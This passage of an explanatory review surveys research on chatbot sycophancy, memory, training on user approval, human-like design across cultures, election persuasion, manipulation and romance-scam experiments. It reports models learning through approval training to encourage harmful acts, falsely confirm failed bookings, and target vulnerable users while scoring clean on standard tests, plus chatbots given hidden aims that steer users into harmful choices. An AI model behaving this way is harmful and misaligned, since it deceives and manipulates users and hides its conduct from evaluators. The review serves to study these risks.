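In these experiments, people filled in a profile just before the conversation. A chatbot with memory builds one over months, and the user may forget what is in it. For example, a man might tell his assistant in March that his landlord is cheating him. When he asks it to explain a service charge in June, the memory system adds the March complaint to the text the model reads. The model may then treat an ordinary bill as further evidence of cheating, even though he didn't repeat the accusation.

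*MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of sycophancy in chatbots with memory, treats this as a problem of deciding how to use a stored memory. The chatbot might use it as evidence, as background or as a guide to the user's tastes, or it might ignore it. The landlord complaint is useful background if the man wants help with a letter to a tenants' association, but it isn't evidence of whether the service charge is correct.

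Memory seems to make models more sycophantic. *PersistBench* (2026) tested five models on 200 questions with and without stored memories. All five were substantially less sycophantic without memories, though they still failed about 30% of the time on average. The model that judged the replies saw the memories in both versions, so it may have marked some replies as pandering to beliefs that the chatbot had never seen. If so, the true effect of memory is larger than the measured one.

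In 2025, OpenAI reported more cautiously that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. These test questions, like the benchmarks of human-like behaviour, are designed to bring out the problem, and they don't measure what users come to believe.

### How training on approval can reward flattery

A chatbot can also learn to flatter without remembering anyone. In an invented example, many people tell a chatbot that they want to quit their jobs tomorrow to sell candles. It writes one of two replies, each half the time. One is "Go for it, trust your gut!" and the other is "Keep the job until the candles pay your rent." Training on approval then works like this:

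1. Users click thumbs-up on 80% of the encouraging replies and 60% of the cautious ones.
2. The average approval is 70%, so the encouraging reply is above average and the cautious one below.
3. Training makes the encouraging reply more likely and the cautious one less likely.
4. The company collects new ratings and repeats the process. As the encouraging reply takes over, average approval rises towards 80%.

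A company's user ratings can improve while its chatbot's advice gets worse, even if nobody asks for flattery and the users are sensible. Someone who asks about a plan to sell candles, for example, rates the reply within seconds, long before finding out whether the candles sell.

A second reward signal can prevent this if it counts for enough. Suppose financial advisers also rate the replies.

| | "Go for it, trust your gut!" | "Keep the job until the candles pay your rent." |
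|---|---|---|
| Users who approve | 80% | 60% |
| Advisers who think it sound | 20% | 90% |
| Total score if users count for half | 50 | 75 |
| Total score if users count for 90% | 74 | 63 |

The cautious reply wins when users and advisers have equal weight, but the encouraging one wins when users have 90% of the weight. The switch happens at about 78%. A company that raised users' weight gradually might not notice a problem until it passed that point.

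### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that is now long out of date, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained the model on the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations and then collected new ones.

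| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations like therapy | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Not having to hear about a failed booking | Say that the booking had worked |
| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

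The model had been through safety training and at first almost always behaved well, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family developed the same problems.

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users did, and gave the model a description of each user. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and to treat the others properly. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve of honest advice and two approve only if the chatbot encourages their harmful behaviour. A chatbot that is honest with everyone scores 98%, but it can score 100% if it tells the two groups apart, so training rewards it for identifying the vulnerable users. This combines the two forms of adaptation, because the chatbot needs personal information to know whom to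 flatter.

Averages hide this kind of behaviour. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the untrained model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Attempts to prevent the harm were only partly successful:

- Mixing safety examples into the training, even when they made up three quarters of it, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
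- Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task it stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to put people off their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

These results show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't show that it usually does. All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The descriptions of the vulnerable 2% also included hints that they were gullible, although the effect persisted without those hints.

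Other research partly supports these findings. Williams and colleagues cite work from about the same time by Wen and colleagues, in which training on ratings from real evaluators taught models to mislead them about factual and coding questions. According to Yazan and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2026 that training models merely to sound warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Neither result shows models picking out vulnerable users, so the evidence for that still comes only from simulation.

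### The update OpenAI withdrew

Five months after the simulation appeared, a milder form of the problem occurred in a real product. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. It believes that the update's thumbs-up signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The same thing happens in the candle example when users' share of the score rises from half to 90%.

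Before the launch, the new version of ChatGPT did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off, and none of the pre-launch tests checked for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The following Monday, OpenAI started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

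The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem. If people like flattery, they will choose the flattering version when asked which they like, and training on thumbs-up ratings had already introduced the same bias. The testers' vague unease was better evidence because it didn't depend on users' approval.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Days later, it added that it would test for sycophancy before launches and allow behaviour problems to block a release. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but people can be satisfied for years with an adviser who never contradicts them.

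This explanation comes from OpenAI itself, which called it an early assessment. The company gave no comparison of versions with and without each change, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

### Praise and agreement

Whether sycophancy changes users is a separate question. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) tested two parts of sycophancy, praise and agreement, separately. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot either took the user's side or kept giving both sides, and either praised the user or stayed neutral. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed, from 1 to 7.

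| | Took the user's side | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

People found the chatbot's agreement less sincere when it came with praise. Those who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more. One man whose chatbot agreed with him in a neutral tone thought it did so because he was "making good points". Several people whose chatbot praised and agreed with them called it disingenuous, and one compared it to a "yes man". Because people notice obvious flattery, it may do less harm than neutral agreement.

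The evidence for this is weak. Each group had only about 56 people, and they rated the praising versions as barely more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81). Opinions of driverless cars didn't change overall. About 70% of people whose chatbot took their side kept or strengthened their original opinion, compared with just under 60% of the others, but Sun and Wang did not report whether this difference could be due to chance.

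### Who should apologise?

Agreement may matter more when the subject is a person's own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often eleven AI models approved of what users had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post, the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time, which is lenient even though the community's verdict isn't always right.

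Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the effects of this leniency. In two of them, people imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

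| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply warm or machine-like (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences between the sycophantic and critical replies. Effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had a settled view of them, but still clear. People reacted to the verdict, but neither a warm, human-like style nor the label for the reply's source made a significant difference to either judgement.

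The size of these effects depends on the comparison. In a 2025 preprint under the same title, Cheng and colleagues explain that one chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and unacceptable. There was no neutral chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether flattery made people more stubborn or criticism made them more apologetic. The real conflicts were also ambiguous, so some people may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers measured what people intended to do but didn't check whether they did it.

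The preprint also shows why companies might hesitate to remove sycophancy. After the live chat, people rated the agreeing chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it for similar questions. Participants called the agreeing and critical chatbots "fair" or "objective" about equally often. "Dependence" in the title is a strong word for these results, since saying once that you would use a chatbot again doesn't show that you depend on it.

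The higher trust seems to conflict with Sun and Wang's finding that flattering agreement looked insincere, but the two studies made different comparisons. Sun and Wang compared the agreeable chatbot with a balanced one, while Cheng compared it with one that told people they had behaved badly, which few people like to hear. The chatbot also has only the user's account of the conflict, so its agreement is easier to take at face value than agreement about driverless cars.

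Studies of persuasion can easily miss this kind of influence because they usually measure how far people move towards a position the chatbot argues for, while a sycophantic chatbot takes the position the user already holds. This may be one reason why sycophancy had no clear link with opinion change in the spoken conversations about feminism. Someone who becomes surer that a quarrel was a friend's fault may lose that friend, even though their position hasn't changed.

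### Beyond a single session

Most of these experiments lasted minutes. In the longest, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers measured whether people felt understood by other humans, how humble they were about their opinions, how favourably they saw themselves and whether they preferred AI to humans for advice. They conclude that sycophantic AI makes dealing with people feel harder and less rewarding over time.

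Including a neutral AI for comparison clearly improves on Cheng's design, because it can separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. The group without AI is less useful, because its members did nothing between the first and last surveys, while everyone else spent twelve sessions thinking about personal problems.

The three-week experiment varied how much the AI agreed with people, but not how much it knew about them. A test of memory would give everyone the same model, switch memory on for some users and off for others over several months, and record what they come to believe, what they decide and whether they still ask anyone else. The participants should be people who already use the chatbot rather than paid volunteers. Companies could run this test far more easily than academics because they already compare chatbot versions on real users, as OpenAI did before its April update.

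## Does human-like design work the same way across languages and cultures?

A chatbot can also adapt its way of talking to suit a whole country rather than one user. This cross-cultural naturalness might make it more persuasive if people trust someone who talks like their neighbours. It might also make foreign propagandists and swindlers harder to spot, because clumsy wording has often given them away.

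### What it takes to sound native

Correct grammar is only part of it, as these invented slips show.

| Part of naturalness | A slip that sounds foreign |
|---|---|
| Grammar and idiom | Telling a German "I'm crossing my fingers" word for word, when Germans press their thumbs |
| Politeness | Writing to an elderly Korean customer in the casual style of close friends |
| Names | Addressing an Icelander as "Mr" plus a last name, when Icelanders go by first names |
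| Humour | Translating an English pun into a language where it has only one meaning |
| Dialect | Answering a chatty question from Cairo in the formal Arabic of news broadcasts |
| Shared references | Suggesting a Thanksgiving menu to a family in Madrid |

Ordinary translation tests mostly check words and grammar, so they miss much of what depends on culture. *Be My Cheese?* (2026) describes a broader test, in which 75 native speakers in 15 places judged translated marketing emails containing puns, idioms and holiday references.

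### Where models still sound foreign

An Iranian taxi driver may tell his passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time," but he expects her to insist on paying. This is taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often don't literally mean what they say. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, on 450 role-play scenarios set in Iran.

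When a scenario called for taarof, a Persian custom of ritual politeness, the models responded appropriately 34% to 42% of the time, compared with 82% for native Persian speakers and 42% for people with no Iranian background. An automated politeness checker rated 84% of one model's replies as polite, although only 42% of them followed the custom.

However, the scenarios were in English. When the researchers translated them into Persian, GPT-4o's score rose by 33 percentage points and DeepSeek V3's rose from 37% to 69%. Someone chatting in Persian would therefore have found the chatbots better mannered than the English results suggest. All five models are now old, and only eleven native speakers provided the comparison.

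Newer models still have trouble with tone. In *The Invisible Gap* (2026), native speakers rated 72 replies written in three Indian languages using Latin letters. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.7 points out of 12 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 9.3. Raters complained most often about the wrong level of formality. They found Gemini 2.5 Flash too formal for a casual chat in all three languages.

A language model that scored the same replies typically differed from the native speakers by about 4 points. It gave one reply 10.4, while a native speaker gave it 3. A company that relies on automated scoring could easily miss how foreign its chatbot sounds.

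Spoken chatbots have similar problems. *τ-Multilingual* (2026) reports naturalness failure rates of 30% to 43% for five voice systems in languages other than English.

Some traces of foreignness are too subtle for readers to notice. For *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a program on European Parliament speeches to tell original German from translated German. One clue was the word "auch" ("also"), which is more common in original German. The program classed 60% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's German passages as translations, even though the model had written them directly in German. But a native speaker who judged a small sample of sentences didn't think any of Gemini's were translated.

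This check was very small, and the native speaker was one of the researchers. Still, a clue that readers don't notice is unlikely to make them wary.

Dialect is even harder to measure. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) found that models vary in how well they keep to a requested Arabic dialect, but part of the variation came from the measuring tool. The tool gave replies to Gulf Arabic prompts an accuracy of zero, even when the replies were clearly colloquial and plausible for the region.

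### Human-like cues in ten countries

The largest test of human-like design across cultures is *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments with 3,500 people in total. Participants chatted by text with GPT-4o about harmless subjects such as food, in the language used for their country's survey. They knew it was a chatbot, and its instructions stopped it from claiming to be human.

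In the first experiment, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with a chatbot for about four minutes. Afterwards, 68% rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it as conscious to some degree. But when people explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They wrote about how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (22.5%).

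Many people will agree that a chatbot is conscious when asked in a questionnaire, but hardly anyone brings it up unprompted. These counts are rough because the researchers who coded the answers often disagreed. Even so, the difference is large enough to matter for the claim that human-like chatbots make people believe the chatbots have minds.

The ratings of human-likeness fell into two groups, averaging 3.98 out of 5 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. People in some countries give higher ratings on almost any scale, which may explain part of this gap. GPT-4o may also have written better in some languages than in others.

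The second experiment largely avoids these problems by comparing people within the same country. It had 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied two groups of cues separately:

- **Design:** The human-like version had a local first name, a human emoji as its picture and an informal style with emojis. The length and speed of its replies varied. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and answered quickly in a neutral, consistent style.
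- **Sociability:** The sociable version showed empathy and warmth, asked friendly follow-up questions and matched the user's style. The other version was factual and kept to the task.

This gives four combinations (a "2×2 design"). The table shows how much more human-like each seemed than the plainest version, on the 5-point scale.

| | Factual | Sociable |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like design | Baseline | +0.18 |
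| Human-like design | +0.20 | +0.39 |

The combined effect was 0.386 points (plausible range 0.25 to 0.52). This is almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, so there is no sign that either group of cues strengthened or weakened the other. The cues did not change how intelligent or competent the chatbot seemed.

### Would people trust it with money?

To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers had each participant play a game with the AI. Participants started with 100 points, each worth 2.5 US cents, and could send any number of them to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI then decided how many to return. For example, someone who sends 40 points keeps 60, and the AI receives 120. If the AI returns 60, the person has 120. Participants gain from sending points only if the AI returns more than a third of what it receives.

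People sent practically the same amount to the most human-like chatbot as to the least human-like one (p = 0.97). Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' equivalence tests ruled out a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation or more. The human-like cues also had no significant overall effect on how much people said they trusted the chatbot.

The game is a limited measure of influence because handing an AI money is different from believing what it says about vaccines or pensions. Participants also knew that the AI's goal was to collect as many points as possible, which gave them good reason to be cautious however friendly it sounded.

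People who talked to the most human-like chatbot did write more than those who talked to the plainest one, by a quarter of a standard deviation. But the most human-like chatbot also wrote more, so people may have been responding to its longer messages rather than its manner. In the contest with expert debaters, however, people did not take more turns with the AI that seemed more human.

The conversations were short and text-only, and all used one model that is now outdated. A frightened patient or a lonely person might react differently from someone chatting about recipes. All the researchers did the work at Google Research. They conclude that the evidence counts against blanket restrictions on human-like design, which suits Google because it makes chatbots. That doesn't make the result wrong, and the data are public, but independent replication would help. An upload problem also kept the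 researchers from formally registering their plan for the second experiment in advance, although they say they followed it.

### Brazil and Japan

The averages hide differences between countries. The combined cues made the chatbot seem significantly more human in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it says that the cues worked reliably in every country.

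With human-like cues, Brazilian participants wrote more, were keener to use the chatbot again, saw it more as a friend and said they trusted it more. But when the chatbot had a human-like design and a factual manner, Japanese participants were less keen to use it again, saw it less as a friend and said they trusted it less.

This contrast is exploratory. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, with only about 100 participants per version in each country. About five of these 108 comparisons would look significant by chance even if the cues had no effect. The researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions about particular countries.

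If the Japanese result is real, it goes against the common idea that Japan's religious traditions make people there more open to human-like machines. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be so familiar with such machines that they notice more quickly when one sounds unnatural. A simpler possibility is that slang and emojis from a stranger are bad manners in Japanese, in which case the chatbot failed because it wasn't natural enough for the culture. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

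### Three elections

Unlike Schimmelpfennig, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that tried to change people's minds, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Nature, December 2025). They randomly assigned people in three countries to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

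| Election | Participants | Timing | Shift among people who opposed the candidate, on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | About 2,300 | About two months before | 3.9 towards Harris, 1.5 or 2.3 towards Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | The week before | About 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | The two weeks before | About 10 |

Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, puts the pro-Trump chatbot's effect in the United States at 1.51 points, while a co-author, Gabriela Czarnek, gives 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Both figures are much smaller than the effects in Canada and Poland. The American shift towards Harris was still about four times the effect of traditional advertising in earlier American elections.

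Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* cites David Rand, a senior author, as saying that about one person in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they planned to vote. But nobody measured actual votes, and an outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that participants had volunteered for the experiment.

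When the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts, its persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland. This fits the finding that chatbots persuade mainly through information density. It also makes it unlikely that fluent, polite Polish could have produced most of the effect by itself.

### Why were Canadians and Poles easier to persuade?

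Culture may not explain why chatbots persuaded people more in some countries than in others. Most Canadians share a language with Americans and watch many of the same programmes, yet the effect was nearly three times as large in Canada as in the United States. Americans were easier to persuade on another subject. When about 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs with a chatbot, their opinions shifted the most of all, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

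The most likely explanation is that people change their minds more easily when they don't yet have a firm opinion. Almost every American had a firm opinion of Donald Trump by 2024, whereas Mark Carney, one of the two Canadian candidates, had entered electoral politics only months before the vote. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* suggests that chatbots could tip elections where many people are undecided. Scientific American reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade.

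Timing doesn't explain the pattern well. The Canadian and Polish experiments took place just before the vote, when one would expect firmer opinions. But the three elections differed in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered.

A larger comparison has the same weakness. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim such as promoting a risky investment, and others read one-sided information cards. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

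On health and public policy, Indian participants were more willing to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus, but fewer of them became more confident in their beliefs.

These comparisons seem to have pooled people who talked to the AI with people who only read the cards. If so, the differences may reflect how people in each country treat petitions, bonuses and rating scales in general. The policies also differed, and Indians discussed local issues such as farm subsidies. The study is a good reason not to assume that results from one country hold in another, but it doesn't show that AI manipulates Indians more easily.

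### Does writing like a native speaker persuade anyone?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of native fluency. Every version of Schimmelpfennig's chatbot wrote in the user's language, so only the style varied. Lin and Akbulut compared countries, but the topics and people differed as well as the culture.

*Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) compared donation-seeking chatbots in English and Japanese. The chatbots were more successful in Japanese, but language models played the donors, and the researchers suspect that these simulated donors were simply more receptive in Japanese.

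The closest to a direct test is a dialect experiment cited by Yazan and colleagues, in which users relied less on a system that sounded like their own social group. A chatbot that imitates a group may seem presumptuous to its members. This is only one experiment, though, and speaking a dialect isn't the same as being fluent.

### Influence campaigns and fraud

There is good evidence that propagandists and criminals use models to write in languages they don't know well. In a May 2024 threat report, OpenAI said that five covert influence campaigns, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, had used its models to produce posts and comments in several languages. The text had fewer mistakes than the campaigns' operators would have made alone. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently from Cambodia, that had used ChatGPT to translate and write messages in Japanese,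 Chinese and English for what looked like romance scams.

There is much weaker evidence that this fluency helps campaigns influence people. OpenAI judged in 2024 that none of the five campaigns had gained a meaningfully larger audience through its models. The company has an interest in saying so, and it sees only what people do with its own products. Still, a campaign can write flawless Polish that hardly anyone reads, so its use of a model is little evidence that it influenced anyone.

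A campaign may not need to hide its origin. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds about either government surveillance or social media. The researchers introduced the chatbot to some people as the American "DiscoveryAI" and to others as the Chinese "ZhengheAI", but it was always GPT-4o.

Before the debate, people trusted the "Chinese" chatbot's character less, though they trusted its ability no less. It still changed their opinions about as much as the "American" one did. Both chatbots wrote the same fluent English, so the experiment tested the effect of the label, not of fluency. It suggests that once people are in a conversation, knowing that a chatbot is foreign does little to protect them from being persuaded, though outside an experiment many might refuse to start the conversation.

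*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) provides the best evidence on covert influence in ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, some used a normal chatbot, while others used one that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. At the end, some of those with the normal chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

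The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, those shifts would be about 0.9 and 9 points. The covert chatbot may have had so little effect because it had to wait until someone raised a relevant topic, such as the economy.

The study did not test posts from fake accounts, which are a different kind of contact. Its results also have little bearing on fraud, where average effects matter less because a swindler who writes to a hundred thousand people in perfect Japanese can make a living if three of them pay.

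## What harms have been shown, and is the design their cause?

Most harms that people blame on chatbots have several possible causes: one of the four design levers, the content of the replies, the user's circumstances, and the aim of whoever runs the chatbot. For example, a swindler's perfect Japanese can contribute to a loss, but so can the victim's debts and the promise of easy money. Experiments have shown that chatbots can lead people into worse choices and false beliefs. The evidence on emotional dependence is mixed, and the evidence on deaths consists of individual cases, most of them still in court.

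### Choosing badly with a biased assistant

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss three imaginary decisions with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Some people were given financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others were given emotional ones, such as how to deal with criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful choice of tracker might be one available only by pre-order from a seller with almost no reviews, and a harmful response to criticism was to take all the blame.

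Participants rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. One version of the assistant was neutral, another secretly promoted one of the harmful options, and a third did the same using a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option, financial | Switched to a harmful option, emotional | Switched to the best option, financial | Switched to the best option, emotional |
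|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for two of the financial results (35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim), but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

The operator's aim most likely caused the gap, since all three versions used the same model and had the same information about each participant's personality. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough by itself, because the list of tactics added almost nothing. That goes slightly too far, as even the version without the list had instructions to consider each person's vulnerabilities before replying.

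Warmth may still have helped. In emotional decisions, the version with the list tried to make the user feel good in 46% of its replies. But the experiment didn't include a cold assistant that was equally manipulative, so it can't show how much warmth contributed.

Few people noticed the manipulation. In the financial group, 87% of people whose assistant had a hidden aim called it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. When the assistant also had the list of tactics, 29% did, so the tactics seem to have made the manipulation easier to spot but no more effective.

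Every participant had an assistant, so some of those who switched to a harmful option after neutral advice might have done so anyway. The products were imaginary, and nobody spent any money. For ethical reasons, the researchers excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who may be easier to manipulate.

### An adviser that is always wrong

An assistant can also do harm by giving wrong answers, like the one that recommended ginger for cancer. Models tend to become less accurate when people make them more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether users learn from experience to ignore a bad adviser.

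Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. In one, they had to say whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would have the smoother surface. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments the adviser was an AI. During the first four discussions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth discussion, it always argued against the participant's answer.

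In the second experiment, 128 students never found out which answers were correct. On the fifth question, which they were unsure about, the adviser that had been wrong on the previous four persuaded 89% of them, and the one that had been right on all four persuaded 90%.

The third experiment was a harder test for the adviser because the fifth question was now one that each participant had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average). The table shows how many people the adviser talked out of their correct answer.

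| Adviser's record in the first four discussions | Participants learned the correct answers | Participants did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People learned to distrust the bad adviser only when they were told the correct answers. Without those answers, the bad adviser did at least as well as the good one, and its ten-point lead could be due to chance. Feedback also has a drawback, because people who had seen the adviser be right four times were easy to mislead when it then argued for something false.

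Outside an experiment, people rarely get feedback like this. Someone who asks about a diet or a pension may not find out for years whether the advice was good, and by then many other things will have affected the result.

### Humans are less convincing

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 and human participants as advisers. All 263 people receiving advice learned the correct answers as they went along. The table shows how often they yielded to their adviser in the fifth discussion.

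| Adviser | Argued for the true answer | Argued for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 78% | 63% |
| Human | 65% | 33% |

The AI's lead over the human advisers was larger for false answers than for true ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Many of the human advisers knew little about the subject. Even when they had to defend the true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the humans'.

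Seeming human can't explain the AI's success, because 94% of the people it advised correctly judged afterwards that it was an AI, and they usually followed its advice anyway. Flattery is a better candidate, since across the experiments an AI that flattered the participant in its first message had about 2.5 times the odds of succeeding. But the experiments didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. GPT-5 also persuaded people even though it flattered them in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older model on the same questions. Most of the AI's success seems to have come from giving a long, fluent explanation.

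This fits the third experiment, where some participants saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct. The hints persuaded 17% of people, while conversations persuaded 42%. Unlike the hints, the conversations contained arguments, so the comparison can't show what the conversational manner added.

The researchers had instructed the AI to give wrong answers, so its aim was part of the cause here too. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake may not defend it as skilfully. Participants also lost nothing by being wrong. When they rated their advisers in the first experiment, they could tell that the bad one was often wrong, but they thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely explanations. A user who can't tell these apart may forgive a biased adviser.

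### A week of texting with a stranger

In August 2026, several news outlets reported that chatbots were better than humans at romance-investment scams, in which a fraudster spends weeks befriending someone before suggesting an investment. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a contest between a chatbot and "human scammers". Its figures match those in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), but the humans in that study were people recruited at a university and given six hours of training, not scammers.

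Participants thought they were in a study of how relationships form online. For seven days, each texted with two strangers, one human and one AI, without knowing that either was an AI. Both strangers tried to build a platonic friendship, and on the last day both asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants and the human 18%. Participants also trusted the AI more overall and felt more connected to it.

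Only 22 of the 32 people who enrolled completed the study, so the difference in compliance amounts to about six people. The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, which some people may have found more useful. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. On the other hand, real scammers have months to practice and to work on each victim, and their victims may be lonelier than volunteers from a university.

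The AI probably succeeded partly because it was attentive. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". It sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, but people accepted its excuses. The human partners had agreed to chat as part of their ordinary jobs, so they may have been less eager.

Human-like speech probably matters more here than in the other experiments, because this kind of fraud depends on the victim believing in a person who doesn't exist. But both partners seemed human, so the study doesn't measure what the human-like cues added. Theft would also require a criminal who intended to exploit the friendship. The deception can hurt even without theft, though. After learning the truth, one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

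Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors, and found that scammers there had started using language models. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% spent their time finding targets and winning their trust by text, which a chatbot could do. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money. The interviews don't show how much more money language models have helped the scammers steal.

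### Loneliness and emotional dependence

A chatbot can cause problems without lying to anyone. People might come to depend on it for comfort and see less of their friends as a result. Emotional dependence means more than heavy use, since somebody who talks to a language-tutoring chatbot for two hours a day may not miss it at all during a holiday.

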